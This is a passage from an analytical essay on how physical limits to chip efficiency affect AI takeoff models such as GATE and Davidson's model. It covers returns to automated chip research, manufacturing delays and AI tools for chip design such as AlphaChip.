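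The table works through this example, which is not in GATE's paper, and adds the logistic curve that Ord uses. It assumes progress would stay at 0.14 OOMs a year without a ceiling.

| Years from the start | Hard cap | Logistic curve | GATE's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5-fold | 4.8-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 10 | 25-fold | 20-fold | 10-fold |
| 15 | 100-fold | 56-fold | 20-fold |
| 20 | 100-fold | 86-fold | 32-fold |
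| 30 | 100-fold | 99-fold | 57-fold |

In GATE's form, the remaining headroom shrinks by about 7% each year, so chips approach the ceiling without reaching it. A 90-fold improvement takes 14 years with a hard cap, 21 years on the logistic curve and 54 years in GATE's form.

The logistic curve slows later than GATE's because its slowdown is based on progress in ordinary units, whereas GATE uses orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the ceiling is a hundredfold improvement, a tenfold improvement is a tenth of the way there in ordinary units but halfway in OOMs.

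Physical limits determine where progress ends, but not which of these paths chips will take. A sudden stop seems unlikely, because different parts of a chip reach their limits at different times. Wires, for example, have improved much less than transistors. However, this does not favor either the logistic curve or GATE's form, since both slow gradually. *GATE* presents its factor as a flexible way to represent different beliefs about limits, rather than as a result derived from physics.

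GATE's form also makes the slowdown depend on when the simulation begins, because the ceiling factor always equals 1 at the start, however close chips already are to their limit. When chips are halfway to the ceiling, their efficiency would improve at half speed in a simulation that began in 2025, but at full speed in one that began when those chips were released. A modeller who restarts the simulation with newer chips has to lower the initial growth rate to avoid this.

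### What happens when the ceiling moves

Davidson ran his model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges of uncertainty. The median simulated takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with 10% shorter than 0.8 years and 10% longer than 12.5. Because many inputs changed at once, this spread does not show how much any one of them mattered, including any hardware ceiling.

GATE's interactive version lets users change the ceiling. Epoch AI warns that the model is most useful for qualitative patterns and that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable. The software searches for the planner's best decisions by trial and error and sometimes fails to find them, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether the results jump. Without this check, a user who tests a different ceiling could mistake a failed search for an effect of hardware limits.

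In a review that Epoch AI published, one reviewer praises GATE for including physical limits but does not test a different hardware ceiling. The reviewer asks how the conclusions would change if growth curves were "logistic curves masquerading as exponential", giving software efficiency as an example. The table above suggests that a logistic curve with the same ceiling would speed up progress in GATE, because the curve GATE uses slows down earlier. A logistic curve would slow progress only if it came with a lower ceiling.

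Another reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, found it unclear how the model handles some of the hardest questions about takeoff, including how returns to software research fall near the limits. The published equations do define how these returns fall, using the same kind of factor as for hardware, but the choice of the factor's shape is just as open for software.

The following table shows the direct effect of changing the hardware ceiling, calculated from GATE's equation alone without running the full model. The calculations start from the paper's initial growth rate of 27.5% a year and assume that this rate would continue without a ceiling.

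| Hmax (FLOP per year per dollar) | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 10.2 | 27.6 | 1,000-fold |
| 10^23 (default) | 9.3 | 21.4 | 100,000-fold |
| 10^25 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 10-million-fold |
| No ceiling | 8.4 | 16.7 | Unlimited |

Raising the ceiling from the bottom of GATE's range to the top increases the largest possible efficiency gain 10,000-fold, but the first tenfold gain arrives only about a year earlier. The second arrives eight years earlier, because chips with the lowest ceiling have used two-thirds of their headroom by the time they reach it.

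The full model could respond more strongly, because the planner knows about the ceiling in advance. A lower ceiling reduces the return on hardware research, so the planner would have reason to move money into software research or buying more chips. Spending less on hardware research would slow hardware progress further, while the extra software research and chips would offset part of the loss.

### Takeoff dates and the final level

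A ceiling changes the date of full automation only if chips get close enough to it before then. How close they get depends on how much of the effective compute needed for full automation comes from better chips.

Before adding the effects of AI automation, Davidson estimates that takeoff would take about eight years. Effective compute has to rise by 4 OOMs in that time. About 1 OOM comes from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run, and the rest comes from better software, better chips and higher spending, which together add about 0.4 OOMs a year. If FLOP/$ doubles every three years, better chips contribute only 0.8 OOMs over those eight years.

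With GATE's form and 5 OOMs of headroom, the contribution from chips would fall from 0.8 to 0.74 OOMs. Making up the difference at 0.4 OOMs a year would take about two more months. With only 2 OOMs of headroom, the delay would be about four months. A hard cap would cause no delay in either case, since chips would not reach it before takeoff ended.

These delays are small because software and spending supply most of the growth in effective compute in this example. They would be larger if takeoff required 8 OOMs of effective compute, or if spending stopped growing. AI that speeds up chip research could also bring chips much closer to the ceiling during takeoff. If the returns to chip research were high enough for this automation to cause an acceleration, the ceiling might then slow that acceleration.

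The choice of endpoint matters too. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also considers the year when the world could run ten billion AIs that each match a human at all cognitive tasks. It uses 10^15 FLOP per second as a standard estimate of the human brain's computation. If each AI needed that much, ten billion would need 10^25 FLOP per second.

At GATE's starting efficiency, chips for that many AIs would cost about $320 trillion, or nearly three years of world output. A hundredfold improvement in FLOP/$ would lower the cost to $3.2 trillion. At 10^21 FLOP/$, the lowest ceiling in GATE's range, the cost would be $320 billion. This endpoint therefore depends heavily on the first 2 or 3 OOMs of progress in chips, but hardly at all on whether the ceiling is 10^23 or 10^25.

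Energy use leads to a similar conclusion. At the H100's efficiency, the chips would draw about 7 terawatts, which is 45% of the world energy consumption that *GATE* assumes. At the CMOS limit for 16-bit numbers, they would draw about 0.2% of that consumption. Better software would reduce both the cost and the energy use.

The ceiling has its largest effect after takeoff, when AI has automated all cognitive tasks and society keeps building more chips. GATE includes a separate limit for this period. Usable compute levels off at 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year because the heat from more computation would damage the environment. The paper gets this number by multiplying the CMOS efficiency limit by 1% of the energy that Earth radiates each year.

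The hardware ceiling determines how much it costs to approach that heat limit. At the default ceiling of 10^23, chips with a total capacity of 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year would cost $2 quadrillion, about 18 years of current world output. They would cost 1,800 years of output with a ceiling of 10^21, and about two months of output with a ceiling of 10^25. Even if an economy automated all its work in the same year under each ceiling, it could end up with very different amounts of computation.

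GATE lets users set the two limits separately, although both depend on the energy efficiency of CMOS chips. If users raise the hardware ceiling because they expect a more efficient kind of chip to replace CMOS, they should raise the heat limit too. If they raise it because they expect cheaper electricity, the heat limit should stay the same.

The final level of effective compute also depends on software, where the disagreement is larger. GATE's parameter table puts the maximum improvement in software efficiency at 10,000-fold (4 OOMs), but its explanation of that parameter puts it at 100,000-fold (5 OOMs). The allowed range is 50-fold to 100-million-fold. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs. That is at least 7 OOMs above GATE's default, a wider gap than the 4 OOMs between the lowest and highest hardware ceilings that GATE allows.

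## When better chips lead to faster chip research

The argument that the chip technology loop would accelerate has four premises:

1. AI can do the cognitive work of chip research.
2. Better chips let the same budget run more AI researchers.
3. The extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of improving chips.
4. Chips are far enough from their limit for this to continue.

A weak version of the loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips power better chip design tools. But as long as human engineers do most of the thinking, faster computers help with only part of the job. If AI did all the thinking, doubling the available computation would double the research workforce.

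### Can AI labour replace chip engineers?

Better chips speed up research this much only if AI can do almost all of the cognitive tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why, using a model of software research on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli finds it implausible that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but simpler models imply this because they treat researchers as interchangeable.

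In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. However many AIs there are, research output cannot exceed

output of the humans alone × (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. With that value, unlimited AI labour raises output about sixfold if half of the tasks still require humans. The limit is about 370-fold if 10% of them do, and about 130,000-fold if 1% do.

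Chip research may have a different σ, but it faces the same problem. More computing power allows developers to run more AI researchers, but those researchers can't necessarily do any new tasks. Developers could also use the better chips to train more capable AIs, which might take over some of the remaining tasks. But much chipmaking knowledge passes from master to apprentice, so the last few per cent of tasks could take a long time to automate.

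### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does take over all the cognitive work. Chip research still needs laboratories, test wafers and machines, which do not multiply when chips improve. A simple way to combine the two inputs is

R = L^(1−α) × K^α,

where R is total research input, L is AI labour, K is physical equipment and α is equipment's share of research. The semi-endogenous equation from the first section, with hardware efficiency H in place of A and R in place of L, becomes

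dH/dt = δ R^λ H^(1−β).

With a fixed budget and unchanged software, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to H, measured here in FLOP/$. If the amount of equipment also stays the same, R rises in proportion to H^(1−α). The growth rate of hardware efficiency is then proportional to

H^(λ(1−α) − β).

Progress accelerates if this exponent is above zero, which means that λ(1−α) must be greater than β. Since r = λ/β, the condition is

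r(1 − α) > 1.

The return r measures the effect of doubling all research inputs. Better chips increase only the AI labour, so the condition multiplies r by labour's share of research. Davidson estimates that r is about 5. If equipment accounts for 30% of research, the product is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, well above the threshold of 1. With r at 5, the condition would fail only if equipment's share exceeded 80%.

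If λ = 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work, an r of 5 implies β = 0.2, and the exponent is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Chips that are four times as efficient would then improve at twice the original rate.

The formula for R keeps equipment's share constant however much AI labour there is. In practice, equipment could become the scarce input as AI labour became abundant, and its share would then rise. Davidson's wild guess is that unlimited AI labour would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. If equipment starts at 30% of research, that guess implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment of about 0.8. Equipment's share would then pass 80% once AI labour reached about 5,000 times the labour of today's human researchers.

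A 200-fold improvement in chips would not cause a 5,000-fold increase by itself. But AI labour might start far above the human level, and better software would increase it further. A shortage of equipment could therefore end the acceleration before chips came close to any physical limit, unless companies built more laboratories.

### What past progress says about returns

Davidson estimates r by comparing two growth rates. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he puts recent growth in FLOP/$ at about 25% a year and growth in real spending on hardware research at about 5% a year. At those rates, FLOP/$ doubles every 2.8 years and spending doubles every 14 years, so FLOP/$ doubles five times for each doubling of spending.

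This ratio equals r if spending has grown steadily for long enough that cumulative spending grows at the same rate. The answer is sensitive to the spending figure, and r would be 2.5 if research inputs had really grown by 10% a year. Davidson describes his investment and returns figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The estimate of r may also be too high because better chips already improve chip design tools. Suppose computers make up 5% of chip research. Spending on them grows by 5% a year, but each dollar also buys 25% more computation each year, so computing input grows by 30%. Total research input then grows by 6.25% a year instead of 5%, which lowers r from 5 to 4.

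Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 20 times in roughly four decades. Density therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research effort, so returns to chip research are better than the 18-fold increase might suggest. This is close to Davidson's figure, although he measures FLOP/$ instead of density.

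Bloom and his co-authors' result implies that an industry relying on human researchers would have to keep hiring more of them to sustain the pace of chip improvement. An automated industry could instead run more AI researchers on the same budget as chips improved. After twenty doublings of FLOP/$, that budget could run about a million times as many, while keeping up the pace would take only about 18 times as much research. A fixed stock of equipment would reduce this advantage, but would be far from eliminating it.

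Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from the same r of 5. They reduce it to 3 because they assume that cognitive labour is 60% of the inputs to hardware research. They then double it to about 6, because AI developers can use extra computation to train more capable AIs as well as to run more of them. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements run out first, and lower it again by an unstated amount because experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its limits.

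The doubling depends on whether larger training runs keep producing AIs that are better at research. The reduction to 4 is harder to interpret, because β already accounts for each improvement being harder than the last. For r to fall, the difficulty has to rise faster than it did in the past.

Davidson and colleagues still expect a return well above 1, but they put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own at only about 65%. That probability is hard to reconcile with a return of 4 unless one seriously doubts that past returns will continue.

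### How a ceiling ends the acceleration

A hardware ceiling is one reason for that doubt. GATE's ceiling function scales the rate of progress by the share of the original orders of magnitude of improvement that remain, so progress slows as hardware nears the ceiling. Combining this function with the equation above shows how long the loop could accelerate. This calculation is illustrative, not a result from GATE or Davidson's model.

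It assumes that AI does all the cognitive work, that budgets, equipment and software stay fixed, and that λ, β and α stay constant. It also assumes that new chips replace old ones immediately, although making enough of them would take many months.

Let h be the remaining headroom in natural-log units, so h = ln(Hmax/H). The growth rate is then proportional to

H^(λ(1−α) − β) × h.

When chips improve by 1%, the extra AI labour, after allowing for harder research, raises the growth rate by λ(1−α) − β per cent. The ceiling lowers it by about 1/h per cent. These effects cancel when

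h = 1/(λ(1−α) − β).

Progress accelerates while the remaining headroom, h, is above a turning point and slows once it falls below. For λ = 1, β = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the turning point is h = 2 natural-log units, which is a factor of 7.4, or about 0.9 OOMs. With 200-fold headroom (2.3 OOMs), progress would accelerate for the first 1.4 OOMs, as chips improved 27-fold, and then slow over the remaining 7.4-fold.

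The acceleration would also be mild. Without a ceiling, chips would improve at 5.2 times the original rate once they were 27 times as efficient. But the ceiling factor would have fallen to 0.38 by then, so the growth rate would peak at about twice its starting level. If chips started with less than 7.4-fold headroom, progress would slow from the beginning, even though r(1 − α) is 3.5.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of headroom and for the logistic curve.

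| Headroom | Gain before progress slows (GATE's form) | Peak growth rate relative to the start (GATE's form) | Gain before progress slows (logistic) | Peak growth rate relative to the start (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 7-fold | 1.3 times | 17-fold | 2.8 times |
| 200-fold | 27-fold | 2.0 times | 67-fold | 5.5 times |
| 2,200-fold | 300-fold | 4.5 times | 730-fold | 18 times |
| 1-million-fold | 135,000-fold | 53 times | 333,000-fold | 385 times |

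The 200-fold figure is the central CMOS estimate for FLOP/J, so that row applies if scarce power limits how many AIs can run. Using it with Davidson's r assumes that FLOP/J responds to research about as well as FLOP/$ does. The 2,200-fold row uses the upper limit for FLOP/$.

With a ceiling, r alone no longer determines the outcome. Past growth rates reveal the ratio of λ to β, but not either value. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes using such growth rates in the conventional model to infer whether AI research would explode. That inference would give the same answer for λ = 1 and β = 0.2 as for λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, because r is 5 in both cases.

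The two cases differ a great deal near a ceiling. If λ is 0.5, researchers duplicate much of each other's work, and the turning point moves from 2 natural-log units below the ceiling to 4. With 200-fold headroom in GATE's form, progress would accelerate only until chips had improved 3.7-fold, and the growth rate would peak just 4% above its starting level, which an observer would probably not notice.

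More capable AIs would have the opposite effect. Davidson and colleagues conservatively assume that doubling hardware efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the productivity of each one, so AI labour rises fourfold. With λ = 1, β = 0.2 and their 60% labour share, progress would accelerate until chips had improved 74-fold, and the growth rate would peak at about 14 times its starting level.

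### Can past returns be extrapolated towards a limit?

Davidson estimated the returns to hardware research from GPUs that still had a lot of room to improve, so his estimate is weak evidence about chips that are close to their limit. He projects that if spending on this research grows by 17% a year, FLOP/$ will eventually grow by as much as 88% a year. At that rate, chips would use up even the 2,200-fold headroom in about nine years.

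Long trends can also end well before they reach a physical limit. Davidson and colleagues use world population as an example of accelerating growth. By their figures, it doubled five times between the year 0 and 2000, and each doubling was faster than the one before. The first took about 1,100 years and the fifth took 40. Population growth has slowed since 2000, although extrapolating the pattern would have predicted another doubling in less than 40 years.

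Davidson and colleagues accept that r will drop below 1 near a physical limit, and that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve. But they argue that returns start high enough to fall a long way first. With r = 5 and α = 0.3, r could fall by more than 70%, to 1.4, before the loop stopped accelerating.

That margin is smaller if the ceiling already affects progress. In GATE's form, the returns that matter for acceleration are

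λ(1−α)/(β + 1/h).

This value is 3.5 far from the ceiling but only 1.8 with 200-fold headroom, so nearly half of the apparent margin disappears before automated research begins.

However, this may count the same slowdown twice. If the ceiling was already slowing chip progress between 2006 and 2022, the β estimated from Davidson's data includes some difficulty that the ceiling caused, and the true β is lower. The most favourable case is β = 0, in which improvements get harder only because the ceiling is near. Even then, with 200-fold headroom, progress would stop accelerating once chips had improved 48-fold.

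The reply is therefore stronger for the first tenfold gain than for the last. If researchers duplicate little of each other's work, the fitted returns allow some acceleration under any of these assumptions about β. But no plausible value of r keeps progress accelerating all the way up to a ceiling like GATE's.

A new kind of chip could raise the ceiling, perhaps towards the Landauer limit. The table suggests that this would allow far more acceleration, but only if research improved the new chips as effectively as it has improved GPUs. Past GPU progress is little evidence that it would, and a new technology might start out less efficient than the mature chips it has to replace.

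### Hardware and software together

Progress can accelerate even if the chip technology loop would not accelerate by itself, because better software also increases the number of AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues say that the returns of loops running together add up. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates.

Suppose r is 0.6 for software and, after allowing for equipment, 0.6 for chips. When cumulative research in both fields doubles, software and chips each become 1.5 times as efficient, so developers can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 13% less time. If only software or only chips had improved, the workforce would have grown 1.5-fold and the next doubling would have taken 32% longer.

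*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a model of the whole economy. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

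The economic loop matters for chips because the calculations above hold budgets and equipment fixed. A richer economy could pay for more AI researchers and more laboratories, so a shortage of equipment would hold back research less.

The paper includes a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of research in other sectors is. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that it becomes infinite in the equations. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's for software.

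The adding rule helps explain why automating 5% of other research could matter if that research has high returns. Suppose that software has an r of 0.9, just too low to accelerate. If AI does 5% of chip research and r for chips is 5, chips contribute 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.15, enough to accelerate. The paper's simulation uses different numbers.

As chips approach their efficiency limit, their contribution to the total feedback falls towards zero. Progress can then keep accelerating only if the other feedback loops are strong enough on their own.

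Even so, the combination could use more of the available headroom. If r for software is 0.5, chips need to contribute only another 0.5. With 200-fold headroom and the same values of λ, β and α as before, chips would contribute that much until they had improved about 87-fold, compared with 27-fold when chip research must sustain the acceleration alone.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the adding rule describes steady growth and a ceiling keeps changing the returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI that improves AI, lists two tasks for future work: measuring returns away from a steady growth path and adding a separate hardware sector.

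The two loops could also fail for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues give 50% odds that software alone would accelerate and 65% odds that chips alone would. If these odds were independent, at least one loop would accelerate in 82.5% of cases, not counting cases where the loops succeed only together. They estimate just 75% for the combination because they expect the returns to be correlated. If more intelligence does little to speed up research, for instance because experiments take a fixed amount of time, both loops will be weak.

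## How fast automated chip research could use up the headroom

Delays matter more for chips than for software because a factory has to make a chip before AI can run on it. The earliest models of automated chip research let these delays shrink without limit, so they are a useful baseline for judging the delays' effect.

### Each doubling in half the time

Ray Solomonoff published a toy model of the chip technology loop in 1985. As Ord retells it, AI takes over the research that keeps chip speeds doubling. Whenever chips become twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third takes 6 months, and chip speed in the model becomes infinite after 4 years.

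The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If research gets harder, each doubling takes more than half as long as the last. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes this point about software and notes that doubling times could still shrink faster if another input also grew, such as the share of the world's computing power used for research.

With the example values from the previous section (λ = 1, β = 0.2 and a 30% share for equipment), the acceleration is milder. Each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and chips reach infinite efficiency after 6.8 years instead of 4.

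Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, refined Solomonoff's model in 1999 and 2003 by asking how much faster each generation of machines has to be for the total time to stay finite. Suppose the first generation takes 2 years and researchers' speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that those running on the tenth generation are ten times as fast as those on the first. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. If speed rises with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast, all the generations together take only 3.3 years. Moravec found that the boundary between finite and infinite totals lies just above the first case, at a speed-up of roughly n log n for the nth generation, with further, ever smaller logarithmic factors.

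This boundary matters less when chips can improve only 200-fold. In the first case, chips never reach infinite speed, but they still become 200 times as fast in just under 12 years. In the second, they do so in 3.2 years.

### Why generation time matters

Moravec's boundary is a special case of Ord's result about generation time. For chips, the generation time runs from when AI researchers begin a design to when AI researchers run on the finished chips.

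Each trip adds a finite improvement, so growth can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many trips fit in before it. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, only a limited number fit into any finite period, so growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large each improvement is. If the times shrink slightly faster, so that the nth trip takes time proportional to 1/n^1.01, infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Growth can then reach infinity even if the improvements are small and shrinking, as long as they add up without limit.

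Solomonoff's doubling times shrink fast enough, but only because his model sets no minimum. The eighth doubling, which would roughly use up 200-fold headroom, would take less than six days. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real loop's time could get arbitrarily close to zero. With a minimum time, growth would settle into the steady exponential described earlier before levelling off.

The table shows how much a minimum time would matter for chips. It is an illustrative calculation, not a result from Solomonoff, Moravec or Ord. A 200-fold gain is about 7.6 doublings, and the first doubling takes two years in every column.

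| Headroom | Doublings | Every doubling takes two years | Times keep halving | Times halve, but never below six months | Times halve, but never below one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 200-fold | 7.6 | 15.3 years | 4.0 years | 5.8 years | 8.6 years |
| 2,200-fold | 11.1 | 22.2 years | 4.0 years | 7.6 years | 12.1 years |
| 1-million-fold | 19.9 | 39.9 years | 4.0 years | 12.0 years | 20.9 years |

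A millionfold gain takes barely longer than a 50-fold gain if there is no minimum doubling time, but 14 years longer if the minimum is one year. In that column the acceleration also ends early, because chips reach the minimum after the first doubling and make the remaining 100-fold gain at a steady pace.

A minimum doubling time also makes the difficulty of research less important. If each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, instead of 50% less, a 200-fold gain takes 6.3 years without a minimum, more than two years longer than in Solomonoff's model. With a one-year minimum, it takes 9.1 years, only about five months longer than the 8.6 years in the table.

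In the last two columns, the limit applies to the doubling time, which can differ from the generation time. If a generation takes a year and makes chips four times as efficient, the doubling time is only six months. Suppose every generation takes exactly a year, but the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third raises it 8-fold and the fourth could raise it 16-fold. Chips would then use up 200-fold headroom during the fourth year, about as quickly as in Solomonoff's model. Ord's result rules out infinite growth in this case, but chips could still use up a small amount of headroom in a few very large steps.

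Ord warns that his categories describe what happens as growth continues forever, and may not fully apply to a process that stops. Chip research with only 200-fold headroom might stop after four to eight generations. The forecast would then depend on how long each generation takes and how much it improves efficiency.

The table also leaves out any slowdown near the ceiling. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes one, in addition to its cap on research spending. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the returns to research (r) fall by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress and reach zero at the physical limit. If r starts at 5 and chips have 200-fold headroom, r would fall to 2.5 after a 14-fold gain. Davidson says physical limits make little difference to his results if they are at 10^25 FLOP/$ or higher. This offers little reassurance about today's kind of chip, since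 GATE's default ceiling is lower.

### From a design to a working data centre

The minimum length of a chip generation depends on which parts of the process have to change. The table gives rough current durations for each step. Some steps overlap, and not every new chip needs all of them.

| Step | Rough time now | What more thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: choosing what the chip's parts do | Months | Most of it, with enough computing power for simulations |
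| Layout and verification: placing the circuits and checking that they work | Months to over a year | Most of it, with enough computing power for simulations |
| Test chip | Five to six months per attempt | The number of attempts, and some waiting in the factory |
| Volume production | Five to six months to the first finished chips | Some waiting, and the share of faulty chips |
| Replacing installed chips | About a year to print as many as already exist | Very little without more factories |
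| New manufacturing process | Two to three years between generations | Analysis and planning, but not the test wafers themselves |
| New factory | Several years | Planning, and perhaps construction methods |
| New kind of lithography (printing circuits with light) | Decades | Research and design, but engineers must still build and test the machines |

The figure of five to six months comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. In 2021 it said that an advanced wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, and that packaging and testing take about 6 weeks more. A factory can rush its most important wafers by reducing the time they wait for machines, but each layer still has to go through the machines in order.

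A company that makes a test chip before its production run goes through this process twice, which takes 40 to 52 weeks. Even if AI finished all the design work instantly, each chip generation would still take nearly a year at today's factory speeds. A company that trusted its simulations enough to skip the test chip could cut this to about six months. These are the two minimum times in the earlier table.

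In a 2024 survey of chip projects by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells design software, only 14% produced a chip that worked properly the first time it was manufactured. AI that found more errors before manufacturing could save several months for each repeat attempt it prevented, which may matter more than designing the chip a few weeks faster.

Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that they designed, verified, built and deployed the company's first TPU, a chip for running neural networks, in 15 months, which is fast for a chip project. If one pass through manufacturing took five or six of those months, instant design work would have shortened the project by about 60%.

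The speed of the feedback loop depends on the whole time from designing a chip to using it, which is longer than the gap between releases. NVIDIA now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, with several teams working on different generations at the same time. A design that starts today therefore can't yet benefit from chips that another team is still developing.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also predicts that the difficulty of printing enough new chips will hold back any hardware explosion at first. The Full Takeoff Model therefore tracks the chips already in use and lets users add a delay between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it.

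How quickly new chips add to the world's total computation depends on how good they are. Suppose factories make as many chips in a year as the world already has, and the old chips stay in use. If the new chips are no better, total computation doubles in a year. If they are twice as good, it doubles in six months, and if they are four times as good, in three months. A developer could also give the first batch to the AIs doing chip research, so the next round of research could begin well before the new chips were common.

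A better chip takes much longer to produce when it needs a new manufacturing process. TSMC began volume production with its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, each after years of development. Even with a process it had already mastered elsewhere, TSMC took from 2021 until late 2024 to build its first advanced factory in Arizona and start volume production there.

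New lithography is slower still. As an example of a feedback loop that takes decades, Ord gives the development of a successor to EUV, the extreme ultraviolet light that prints the smallest features on today's chips. ASML shipped prototype EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV in 2019.

Davidson and colleagues expect anyone trying to speed up AI to begin with the improvements that have the shortest delays. After software, the next fastest are new chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting. As those gains run out, developers would turn to slower improvements and to shortening the delays themselves, for example by inventing faster ways to build factories. A generation could therefore become longer if the quick improvements run out before AI finds ways to speed up the slow ones.

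### How much unlimited thinking could help

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which doubling FLOP/$ takes a million researcher-years. Two million human-level AIs would finish that work in six months. Davidson thinks the first doubling after full automation could take months or less, unless a shortage of equipment slows it down.

He also estimates that each AI would contribute about 60 times as much research as a human. He attributes a factor of three to working without sleep or leisure, a factor of two to better motivation, and a factor of ten to speed. One AI that thinks for 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year wastes less effort than 1,000 people who each work for one year, because it doesn't duplicate its own work. With λ = 2/3, which is roughly Davidson's best guess, this advantage is 1,000^(1/3), or ten.

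Laboratories and factories would not speed up in the same way. A researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast would experience a 14-week wait for a test wafer as about 270 years.

Davidson's wild guess, described earlier, is that unlimited AI labour would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold if nobody added more equipment. The existence of some limit follows from a standard economic formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses to explain a similar objection about software:

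output = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is equipment, L is labour, α is the weight on equipment, and ρ is another way to express the elasticity of substitution. If ρ is below zero, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output cannot exceed K × α^(1/ρ). If K and L both start at 1, the largest possible speed-up is α^(1/ρ).

With equipment's weight at 30%, a hundredfold limit corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26, equivalent to the elasticity of about 0.8 from the previous section. This limit changes a lot with small changes in ρ. At −0.5, unlimited labour would speed up research only 11-fold. Davidson's model has a similarly severe limit for the wider economy, where the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold with the same technology and physical capital. He expects research to benefit much more, because brilliant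 minds running at high speed can do more for research than for supplying everyday goods and services.

Taken at face value, a hundredfold speed-up would shorten a two-year doubling to about a week. This may be possible for a design that engineers can test in simulation, but it is much less plausible for a manufacturing process. If developing a process takes eight rounds of test wafers, each dependent on the results of the last, then at 14 to 20 weeks per round the wafers alone take two to three years. A hundredfold speed-up would cut a three-year programme to 11 days, too short for even one round.

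AI could learn more from each wafer, or replace some rounds with better simulations. But simulations of new materials must be checked against measurements from physical experiments. Davidson's guess is therefore more plausible for chip design than for chip manufacturing, and even a hundredfold increase in good designs would not make finished chips arrive a hundred times as fast.

### What AI has done in chip design so far

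The best-known example is floorplanning, in which engineers decide where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained an AI system to do this by trial and error. They reported that the system produced floorplans in less than six hours that were at least as good as those human experts took months to make. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

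In 2024 Google DeepMind published results for three generations of TPU. On the blocks that AlphaChip placed, the wires were shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers, by 3.2% for the first of these chips, 4.5% for the second and 6.2% for the third. Shorter wires use less energy, but cutting wire length by 6% in part of a chip is tiny compared with 200-fold headroom. The reported time saving, from months to hours, is much larger than the gain in quality.

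Other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than existing tools. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on public circuit designs. An older search technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test was unfair because the critics had used far less computing power and had not trained the system on other chips first.

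Google compared AlphaChip with its own engineers on its own chips, while the critics compared it with other software on public circuits. AlphaChip could therefore beat the engineers and still lose to the best software. Outsiders can't easily check Google's comparison because its TPU designs are secret.

More recent systems use language models to write and improve the code that describes a circuit. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system that repeatedly rewrites computer code and keeps the best versions. The system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that TPU engineers had already heavily optimised. The engineers confirmed that the change was correct and included it in a forthcoming chip. According to the paper, however, other design software caught the same improvement later in the process, so the finished chip might have been just as good without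 AlphaEvolve.

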